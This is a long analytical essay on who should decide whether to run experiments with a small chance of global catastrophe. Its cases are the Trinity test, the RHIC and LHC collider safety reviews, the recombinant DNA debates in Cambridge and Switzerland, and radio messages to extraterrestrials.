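The American public got an explanation eight months after Trinity, when the navy was planning further tests. Bethe (1946) wrote that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, and that the same elements don't explode at the centres of ordinary stars, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. He added that physicists should check any improved bomb afresh before testing it. That month another physicist, Percy Bridgman, complained privately that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. He feared that a public backlash might destroy the freedom of science.

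### Three in a million

People often repeat that the Manhattan Project accepted a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance had been any higher, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

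No known calculation produced the figure of three in a million. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, noted that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which anyone could derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Bethe had argued in print in the 1970s that Buck misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. Ball found that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wondered how much of the interview took place. However, Kent observed that Compton seems never to have corrected the story. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

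The figure is therefore almost worthless as an estimate of the risk. According to Bethe, Compton hadn't seen the calculations. If Compton did give the figure, it shows how much risk one senior scientist thought he could accept on everyone's behalf.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, produced its first collisions in 2009 and reaches much higher energies.

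Critics feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until nothing else was left. A collision might also tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached.

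The main argument for safety is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could cause these disasters, the Moon and stars should no longer exist. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005 by considering when the Earth formed. If space often collapsed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

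Strangelets and black holes further complicate the comparison with cosmic rays. A collider's two beams meet head-on, so whatever they create may be almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and its products fly onwards at great speed. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray might break up before it came to rest in the Moon, and a small black hole made the same way might pass straight through the Earth.

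Brookhaven commissioned its safety review in 1999, after a letter in *Scientific American* and an alarming newspaper story. Four physicists, including Wit Busza, who led one of RHIC's experiments, found strong theoretical reasons to rule out all the disasters. They also used the survival of the Moon as a check on the risk from strangelets. Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN separately checked that risk using the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets formed in space would sometimes fall into stars and, if dangerous, make them explode.

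In 2003 a CERN group found no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC. By then some theorists had suggested that the machine might produce black holes if space had extra dimensions. The group relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that such small black holes would evaporate at once, though nobody had observed this evaporation. In 2008 a second CERN group argued that even if black holes didn't evaporate, any that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast-moving black holes that cosmic rays would make. Four of this group's five members worked at CERN. The later argument was better because it didn't depend on an unobserved effect, though an outsider might be suspicious that the conclusion had stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

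### A small limit can still mean many deaths

The Moon's survival puts only an upper limit on the risk from strangelets, and that limit depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and slow down. Kent multiplied the published limits for ten years of RHIC by the world population at the time, about 6 billion, to get upper limits on the expected number of deaths. For Dar's main result, this is 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths.

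| Calculation | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe | Upper limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are not estimates of how many people RHIC would kill. Kent accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right, and he didn't dispute the theoretical case for safety. He objected to physicists who treated the limits as reassuring by themselves. The first version of the Brookhaven report described limits as high as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A revision dropped the phrase after Kent complained, but as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought fresh approval on the revised text. Dar's group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500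 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. Their limit on the risk was 1 in 50 million for each run, so the calculation allowed for about one destruction of the Earth over that period.

Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance through a radiation leak. A gamble that has the same expected number of deaths and might also end humanity is at least as bad.

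Kent then looked for a consistent standard. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applied to the whole population, the same standard requires a yearly risk of catastrophe far below 10⁻¹⁵, and even lower if future generations count. This standard ignores the experiment's benefits, and Kent conceded that a case for RHIC could be made with a break-even calculation that included them. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one. Physics can't determine which standard to use, though they differ by at least a factor of a million.

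### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote the overall risk as

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the safety argument. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe in those cases is one in ten thousand. Flawed reports then contribute a risk of one in ten million, and the overall risk is about 100 times the figure in the report. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

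Good physicists make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. The American atomic bomb programme failed for two years to consider using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb, until British scientists explained that slow ones would produce only a fizzle (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Kent's own paper gave one of the Brookhaven limits as twice its true value, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried the figure.

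The hardest probability to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety report doesn't mean the danger is real. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, stable strange matter must exist, some of it must be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make it. If these conditions were independent and each had a 1% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in a million, and many physicists would put the chances much lower.

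One remedy is to add a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 review did this by adding evidence from dense stars to Hawking's theory. The benefit is smaller for strangelets because, as Kent noted, the limit from the Moon depends on theories about how strangelets behave.

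### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had written the letter to *Scientific American*, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii. They argued that the government should have studied the environmental effects of the LHC before helping to build it. The judge dismissed the case that September. She ruled that the law applied only to a "major federal action", and that the US role did not qualify because the country had paid less than a tenth of the cost and had no control over the machine. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for other reasons. It found that Wagner's fear of harm was too speculative to give him standing to sue, and that an American study would not have protected him because CERN ran the experiments.

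In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the start-up of the Large Hadron Collider. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to use its membership of CERN to act against the experiments. The judges held that a complainant must explain how a feared catastrophe could happen, however large it would be, and that general distrust of established physics isn't enough.

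None of these courts decided the scientific questions for itself. The challengers had to show a danger, so the experiment was permitted by default and any uncertainty counted in its favour.

### Who else might review an experiment

Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a federal board should review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also wanted officials to compare costs and benefits. If human extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, a yearly chance of one in ten million has an expected cost of $60 million a year. The calculation is easy given a probability, but the physicists disagreed about the probability. An American board would also have had no authority over CERN.

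The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges could review a dangerous experiment without settling the physics. They could ask whether the theory had recently changed, whether the calculations might contain errors, and whether the people who made them were biased or careless. Judges already consider questions like these when they weigh other kinds of testimony.

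Christopher Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, develops this into a more general legal test of whether a risk assessment is currently as reliable as it should be. Courts or an international body could apply it. An assessment that failed the test wouldn't automatically lead to a ban. Arvidsson designed the test for cases in which nobody knows the probability, few people understand the science, and almost all of those people have a stake in the outcome.

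Such a test would have counted against the 1999 Brookhaven review, because one of its authors led an experiment at the collider and its first version was wrong about what its own limits meant. Yet the review's conclusion was correct, so sending it back for more work would have delayed a harmless experiment, probably without serious consequences, and banning the experiment would have been a wrongful refusal. Judging an organisation instead of its physics can also mislead. In September 2008, nine days after the LHC started up, a faulty electrical connection released tonnes of helium and shut the machine down for more than a year. That was a good reason to doubt CERN's electrical checks, but not its reasoning about neutron stars.

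### How much credit the experts deserve

The experts were right. Baum notes that governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since Trinity, the largest about 2,500 times as powerful as that test. In 1979 two weapons physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about 20 times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

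A public vote would have added almost nothing to what the physicists knew about nitrogen or neutron stars. It might also have stopped the Large Hadron Collider, a harmless machine, because voters feared black holes. The physicists had a well-tested theory and evidence from billions of years of natural particle collisions, while experts assessing an entirely new organism would have much less to draw on.

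But the physicists also decided how small the risk had to be, a question on which they had no special knowledge. Kent recommended agreeing on that limit well before any particular experiment and having experts with no stake in the result assess the risk. A parliament or a citizens' assembly could set the limit, and physicists could then determine whether an experiment met it. This would leave open whether people abroad would also have to consent.

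The reviews also came late. CERN published its 2008 report less than three months before the LHC started up, when refusal would have meant abandoning a machine that had cost billions. According to Ord, the Manhattan Project employed about a thousandth of the American population at its peak. Reviewers in that position may still be honest, but they know that a refusal would be very unwelcome.

The world's survival is weak evidence that the procedure was sound. If a committee approved ten experiments that each had a 1% chance of ending the world, there would be a 90% chance of surviving them all and the committee appearing to have a perfect record. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence, because they tested the reasoning as well as the outcome, and they confirmed that Bethe and Konopinski had understood the danger. They don't show whether the project's leaders would have cancelled Trinity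 if the calculation had gone the other way. Apart from Compton's disputed figure of three in a million, there is no sign that anyone had decided beforehand what result would stop the test.

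## Genetic engineering decided by citizens: Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Switzerland

Citizens in at least two places helped make decisions about genetic engineering, whereas no member of the public voted on the Trinity test or the Large Hadron Collider. Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents whether research could continue in the city, and Switzerland held national votes in 1998 and 2005.

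### Why biologists stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from more than one source. In the method that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed in California in 1973, an enzyme cuts out a piece of one organism's DNA, and the researcher joins it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid passes the foreign DNA on to its descendants.

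Researchers usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people feared that a strain carrying the wrong genes might transmit cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, because the virus causes tumours in hamsters. Then another team moved frog DNA into bacteria. That experiment increased the fear that dangerous genes could cross between species and escape, but also encouraged entrepreneurs, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

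In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but scientists generally complied. They gave up little, since few laboratories could do the work yet and the pause lasted only until the following February.

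### What the scientists settled at Asilomar

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that the meeting was meant to review the science and find ways to deal with the hazards. About 140 people came, mostly molecular biologists whom the organisers had invited, along with a few lawyers, officials and journalists.

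Nobody there could give a reliable figure for the danger or the benefit. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the new methods had no practical application yet, though important ones were expected.

The meeting's participants decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to a rough ranking of the danger. Physical precautions included sealed cabinets and controlled air flow. As a biological precaution, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive if they escaped the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. The guidelines bound NIH-funded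 scientists but not private companies.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, summarises the harsher charge that an elite set a narrow agenda to justify governing itself. The organisers did keep biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the programme. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is this model of self-regulation rather than any particular rule. Some participants had the opposite complaint. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake.

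The scientists at Asilomar had a stake in the answer, as did the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider. They did accept rules that slowed their own work, which counts in their favour. But other people who might catch an escaped microbe, such as laboratory cleaners, had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable.

### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard planned to convert part of its biology building into a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, with lower air pressure inside to keep air from flowing out. Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, who was "frankly terrified at the idea of playing evolution", according to Gizmodo. A local weekly newspaper ran an exposé, and the city council called a public hearing.

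The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard. Cambridge Day quotes his warning that something might "crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The first hearing was on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes high school students singing "This Land is Your Land" before professors and deans testified.

At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the halt covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4, so less dangerous work could continue. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise the city. The council later extended the halt by three months, and then by 30 days when Vellucci failed to win a 90-day extension, for a total of about seven months.

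### Eight residents and a hundred hours of evidence

The city manager chose eight residents for the board, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. Daniel Hayes, who sold heating oil and had once been mayor, chaired it. The others included a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former councillor and a philosopher of science.

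The residents had to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. They started in late August and met about twice a week for four months, spending more than a hundred hours on the subject. Scientists on both sides came to explain the biology and the NIH rules. At one session the board had the scientists argue the case and question each other as if in court, with the residents as the jury.

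In January 1977, Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board had unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. The board said laboratories should check that their bacteria really were the weakened strain, test them for resistance to antibiotics, and monitor whether they survived in workers' intestines. It also recommended that a permanent city committee oversee the work.

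The council made the recommendations law on 7 February, Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance also required safety training for staff and, as the National Library of Medicine notes, gave laboratory technicians a place on the committees that reviewed experiments. The technicians were the people most likely to be infected by anything that escaped. The Harvard Crimson's *Town-Gown Relations* treats the case as a precedent for citizen control of science, even though the citizens had let the research proceed.

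In December 1977, three former members of the review board advised the new city committee to look broadly at the research (Dahl 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

### What happened to safety and business

In 1976 people feared that *E. coli* would spread cancer or a new plague, but this never happened. An NIH team also tested the danger directly, in a high-security laboratory, by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*. The DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed little special containment. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

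Because of the dispute, Tom Maniatis, a young biologist at Harvard, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York State. In 1978 his colleague Walter Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to copy the human insulin gene, because the NIH rules required P4 containment for the work. A group working with Genentech, a Californian company, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover.

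Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance didn't keep companies away. The city extended its rules to private companies in 1981, and Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, opened a laboratory there soon afterwards. Maniatis returned to Harvard and co-founded another company, Genetics Institute. People in the industry have often argued that clear local rules helped, because companies knew what they had to do and residents had already debated the issue. That is plausible, though the companies might have come anyway because Harvard and MIT were there.

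### Two Swiss votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. The amendment passes only if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the regions that make up the country.

The first such vote on genetic engineering, on 7 June 1998, was on a proposal to ban genetically modified animals, any release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Thousands of scientists marched against it because medical research depends on modified mice. About two thirds of voters rejected it, on a turnout of about 41%.

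The second proposal was much narrower, asking voters to keep Swiss farming free of genetic engineering for five years. Farmers could not grow modified crops or keep modified animals for food, but research, field trials and imports of approved modified food could continue. An alliance of the farmers' union, environmental and consumer groups and the Greens backed the proposal (Hirter 2005). The government and parliament opposed it, though the lower house split 92–92 and its president broke the tie (Gen-ethisches Netzwerk 2005).

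On 27 November 2005 the proposal won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. Hirter and Linder, in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, give the turnout as 42.3%, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters voted for it.

### A five-year pause that may last 25

One purpose of the moratorium was to gain time for research on the risks. The government funded National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59), which ran from 2007 to 2011 and included field trials of modified wheat. In 2008 activists wrecked part of a trial near Zurich. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later calculated that every franc spent on research in the field trials required another 78 centimes for security.

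NRP 59's steering group reported in 2012 that modified plants posed no greater risk in principle than conventionally bred ones. Any breeding method can produce a harmful plant, so regulators should assess the plant and its use, whatever method produced it. This answered the general question that voters had allowed time to study, though it didn't mean that every modified crop was safe.

Parliament has nevertheless extended the moratorium five times. The dates and reasons in the table come from the Swiss Federal Council's 2021 message to parliament, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes*, and from Isliker, Fischer and Hettich (2026) in *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*.

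| Decision | End date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, 2005 | 27 November 2010 | Time to study the risks; farming free of genetic engineering; consumers' wishes |
| Parliament, 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Wait for NRP 59; prepare rules for growing modified and other crops side by side |
| Parliament, 2013 | 27 November 2017 | Public opposition; crops without modification as a mark of Swiss quality |
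| Parliament, 2017 | 31 December 2021 | The same |
| Parliament, 2022 | 31 December 2025 | Legal questions about new techniques; wait for the European Union |
| Parliament, 2025 | 31 December 2030 | Time to pass a law on the new techniques |

The moratorium was a period of learning until 2012, but the findings that came then didn't change the decision. In 2017 parliament also rejected the government's proposed rules for growing modified crops beside others, and withdrew its earlier instruction to write them. This ended the preparations that would have made it practical to lift the ban.

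A new method also renewed the uncertainty. In 2012, the year NRP 59 reported, researchers described how to use CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, which lets breeders make small changes without adding genes from another species. In 2021 the government argued that there was too little data to judge gene-edited plants, although farmers in the Americas had been growing some for about ten years. If each new method restarts the study period, a moratorium can go on indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

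Isliker, Fischer and Hettich doubt that the moratorium is still proportionate, or even constitutional, now that protecting health and the environment no longer justifies it. They work in a research programme on innovation in plant breeding. Their case is strongest against the claim that the science is still unclear, but a country may prefer a certain kind of farming for other reasons. When the government consulted on the fourth extension, 80% of those who took a position supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. The federal commission on biological safety opposed the extension, but the commission on ethics supported it.

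Refusal seems to have done little harm so far. The government found no measurable effect on the economy, and in 2021 no company had applied to sell modified seed in Switzerland. The government also found no harm to research, but Isliker and colleagues point out that a new field trial takes about six months to prepare and six more to approve, which discourages applied work. Refusing crops that resist drought or disease could cost the economy more.

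The lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension in March 2025 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025), and the upper house agreed in June. The government has meanwhile drafted a law that would exempt some gene-edited plants from the moratorium, as long as they contain no genes from unrelated species. Each would need a risk assessment unless regulators had already approved a comparable plant. *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025), by the campaign group Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, argues that the draft undermines precaution and consumers' freedom to choose.

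Opponents also tried to force a third popular vote. In February 2026 they submitted, by their own count, more than 137,000 signatures calling for strict controls after the moratorium, according to Le News' *Swiss anti-GM initiative gathers enough signatures for a vote* (2026). Officials found only about 96,200 of them valid, too few to force a vote. Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* reports that the organisers believe thousands of signatures went missing and have filed a criminal complaint. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to much looser rules. naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques* explains that the European Union will treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, which puts pressure on Switzerland to do the same.

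### Taleb's argument from ruin

NRP 59 compared the ordinary risks of modified and conventional plants. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks such comparisons miss the point. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues argued that modified crops belong with "ruin" problems, in which a single loss is irreversible. A gambler who repeatedly bets everything will eventually lose everything, however good the odds. Likewise, if a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying civilisation, the chance of destruction is about 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand.

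They would therefore forbid any technology that carries a real risk of global ruin, and place the burden of proof on its developers. They don't apply this rule to everything dangerous. They regard the harm from a nuclear reactor as mostly local, whereas a modified plant can reproduce and spread, and farmers around the world may plant the same variety. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, describes the fear as being that a modified crop will become so attractive that it replaces other varieties everywhere, then a new disease will destroy it and humanity will starve. The lab replied that this ignores how plants and farming work.

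The American maize blight of 1970 supports parts of both positions. A fungus destroyed about 15% of the crop because most farmers had planted hybrids with the same genetic weakness, which shows that uniform crops are dangerous. But conventional breeding had produced those hybrids, and seed companies soon replaced them with resistant ones.

The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), thought the mathematics rigorous but the principle too absolute and the biology naive. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, the risk consultant David Ropeik objected that the studies Taleb's group cited don't point to ruin, even if taken at face value. Another article on that site, which favours biotechnology, disputes that "genetically modified" names a meaningful class of risk. Swiss law illustrates the difficulty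 with the category by exempting plants whose DNA breeders have altered at random with radiation or chemicals.

In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) told Charles, a biologist, that their argument was about risk and didn't rest on biological data. The statistician Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to this view. But calculating the risk of ruin requires a yearly probability, and only biology can help to estimate it. The argument also requires that probability to stay high. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1% a year as people learn, the total risk never exceeds about 1%. Most people would still find a 1% chance of ruin far too high, so the argument depends on whether the starting probability is close to 1 in 10,000 or practically zero. Taleb and his co-authors gave no good reason to think it is high.

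### Trade rules and national caution

A country that refuses genetically modified crops may also have to defend that decision to its trading partners. Between 1999 and 2003 the European Union approved no new modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members accept limits on the health rules they impose on imports.

In 2006 a WTO panel ruled largely against the Union. It found that the general halt had caused "undue delay" in decisions on applications, and that separate bans in six member states were not based on a proper risk assessment. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the Union's own scientific committees had already assessed these products and had not found that they posed a danger. The panel didn't decide whether modified food was safe, and it left the Union free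 to require approval before sale.

Under this reading, voters' disagreement about how much risk to accept doesn't make the evidence insufficient. A government can set a strict level of protection, but it still has to connect its ban to an assessment of the danger, which is hard to do under deep uncertainty.

The Swiss government has repeatedly concluded that it can't say for certain whether its moratorium complies with WTO rules. Since 2015, the European Union has partly avoided the conflict by assessing a crop's safety centrally while letting each member state refuse to grow it for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Voters and their governments can then decide whether they want a crop grown in their country without having to claim that it is dangerous.

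### What the citizens could judge, and for whom

The Cambridge board is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical question. Its members had four months, access to experts who disagreed, and a narrow task. They rejected Vellucci's alarm but concluded that the NIH rules needed additions. They asked for workers' intestines to be monitored, which addressed the main scientific doubt, whether weakened bacteria could survive in people. Still, one good decision could be luck, and the board might have done worse if it had had to invent safety levels rather than start from ones scientists had designed.

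Swiss voters had far less time to study the subject, but they distinguished between proposals. They rejected a ban that would have damaged medical research and accepted a temporary one that exempted it. The 2005 vote is harder to judge than the Cambridge decision because much of it concerned what kind of farming people wanted, a question on which geneticists have no special authority. A vote based on the belief that modified crops are inherently more dangerous to eat or grow is harder to defend.

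Neither Cambridge nor Switzerland could protect itself from decisions made elsewhere. Cambridge could halt Maniatis's experiment in the city, but he could move it to New York. Swiss voters kept modified crops out of Swiss fields while farmers abroad planted them on nearly 200 million hectares. If Taleb were right that modified crops risk global ruin, the Swiss moratorium would do little to prevent it, though it might preserve some unmodified seed. A national vote would offer even less protection against modified organisms designed to spread.

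People living elsewhere also had no way to protect themselves from the voters' choices. Boston is just across the river from Cambridge, and Somerville borders Cambridge to the north. Their residents could have caught an escaped microbe as easily as anyone at Harvard, but they had no seat on the board and no vote on the council that accepted its advice.

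## Messages to extraterrestrials: a risk any one group can take

Cambridge could halt a laboratory inside its own borders, but a group that wants to send a radio message to another star usually needs permission only from whoever controls a large transmitter. Scientists call this messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), as distinct from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers only listen for signals. A message could attract a hostile civilisation and harm everyone on Earth, or attract a friendly one and bring knowledge that humans might never gain alone.

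### What people have sent

In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a description of human biology and astronomy towards a distant star cluster. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) reports that about four people developed the message. Later groups aimed at much closer stars, from which a reply could arrive sooner. The table lists four of the messages.

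| Sent | Message | Distance in light years | Earliest possible reply | Who chose the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Arecibo message | 25,000 | About the year 52,000 | About four people |
| 1999 | Cosmic Call | 52 to 69 | About 2103 | Two people |
| 2008 | A Message from Earth | 20 | About 2049 | Users of the social network Bebo |
| 2017 | Message to Luyten's Star | 12 | About 2042 | METI International, a private group |

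Cosmic Call cost about $100,000, much of it from small donations, and perhaps 20 people helped send it from a radar station at Evpatoria in Crimea. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) recounts how officers in Kyiv stopped the transmissions after hearing that they were dangerous and that American stations had refused to send them. Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian radio engineer in charge, hurried to Kyiv to reassure the officers, and the transmissions resumed.

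Half a million Bebo users helped choose the content of the 2008 message, but they didn't decide whether to send it. In 2017 the public didn't even help choose the content. A critic writing in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) complained that the senders had kept their message secret for a month, and argued that such a group speaks only for itself.

### Why nobody can estimate the harm or the benefit

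Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, wrote the value of sending a message as

*U* = *pM* + *B* − *C*,

where *p* is the chance that another civilisation detects it and *M* is the expected value of whatever that civilisation does in response. *B* covers benefits that need no reply, such as public education, and *C* is the cost of transmitting.

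The probability *p* depends partly on how many civilisations exist. Published guesses for our galaxy run from one (ours) to 10,000 or more. If there were 10,000, spread evenly, the nearest would be about 2,500 light years away and each exchange of messages would take about 5,000 years. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a message aimed at one star would have at most about a one in ten million chance of reaching a civilisation. These odds offer limited reassurance because they rest on a guess about how often life becomes intelligent, and Earth is the only known example.

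The response is even harder to predict. *M* could be hugely positive, hugely negative or close to zero, and Haqq-Misra and his colleagues declined to put a number on it. Nobody can calculate or measure the ethics of a civilisation that may not exist, the way the physicists at Los Alamos could calculate how quickly hot air loses energy and later measure how readily nitrogen fuses.

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018), by one of the same researchers, tries to prove that no procedure could settle whether contact would be good or bad. It compares this question with the halting problem, which asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve that problem in general. The proof fails because it argues that someone who could solve the halting problem could settle the question about contact, when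 it needed to show that someone who could settle the question about contact could solve the halting problem. Even so, the question can't be settled in practice without finding a civilisation, because no other observation would reveal how it behaves.

Haqq-Misra concluded that a moratorium meant to last until people knew more would amount to a ban on messages until astronomers detected a signal. This is slightly overstated, because people could learn something useful without a signal. The Centauri Dreams critic bet that if there is life within 50 light years, humans will have found it by 2100. Knowing which nearby planets had life, or that none did, would change the odds of reaching any inhabitants, even if their intentions remained unknown. Waiting a few decades for that knowledge would also be a short delay if an exchange takes centuries.

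### The arguments for and against sending

The most common defence of messaging is that Earth is already detectable. Oxygen in the atmosphere has been a sign of life for about two billion years, and radio and radar signals have leaked into space for about a century. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compared these leaks with deliberate messages by estimating how far away a receiver of one square kilometre could detect them. Such a receiver could detect the narrowest signals from the Arecibo radar up to 200,000 light years away, but only in the few directions where the beam pointed. It could detect the message of Lone Signal, a 2013 project, only up to 1.5 light years away, about a third of the way to the nearest star. Baum, one of the paper's authors, has disclosed that Lone Signal paid him to help assess the risk of its transmissions.

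The writer David Brin, who opposes messaging, thinks the signals Earth already leaks are far too weak for anyone to notice. The astronomer Seth Shostak replied that any society able to threaten Earth would be centuries ahead of us and have much better receivers. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports their exchange at a 2015 press conference. If Shostak is right, a message adds little danger, but also little benefit unless the recipients find it easier to understand than stray radar. A powerful message could bring both danger and benefit if Brin is right. The fact that Earth already leaks signals is therefore a better defence of the weak messages of the past than of a stronger programme meant to succeed where they failed.

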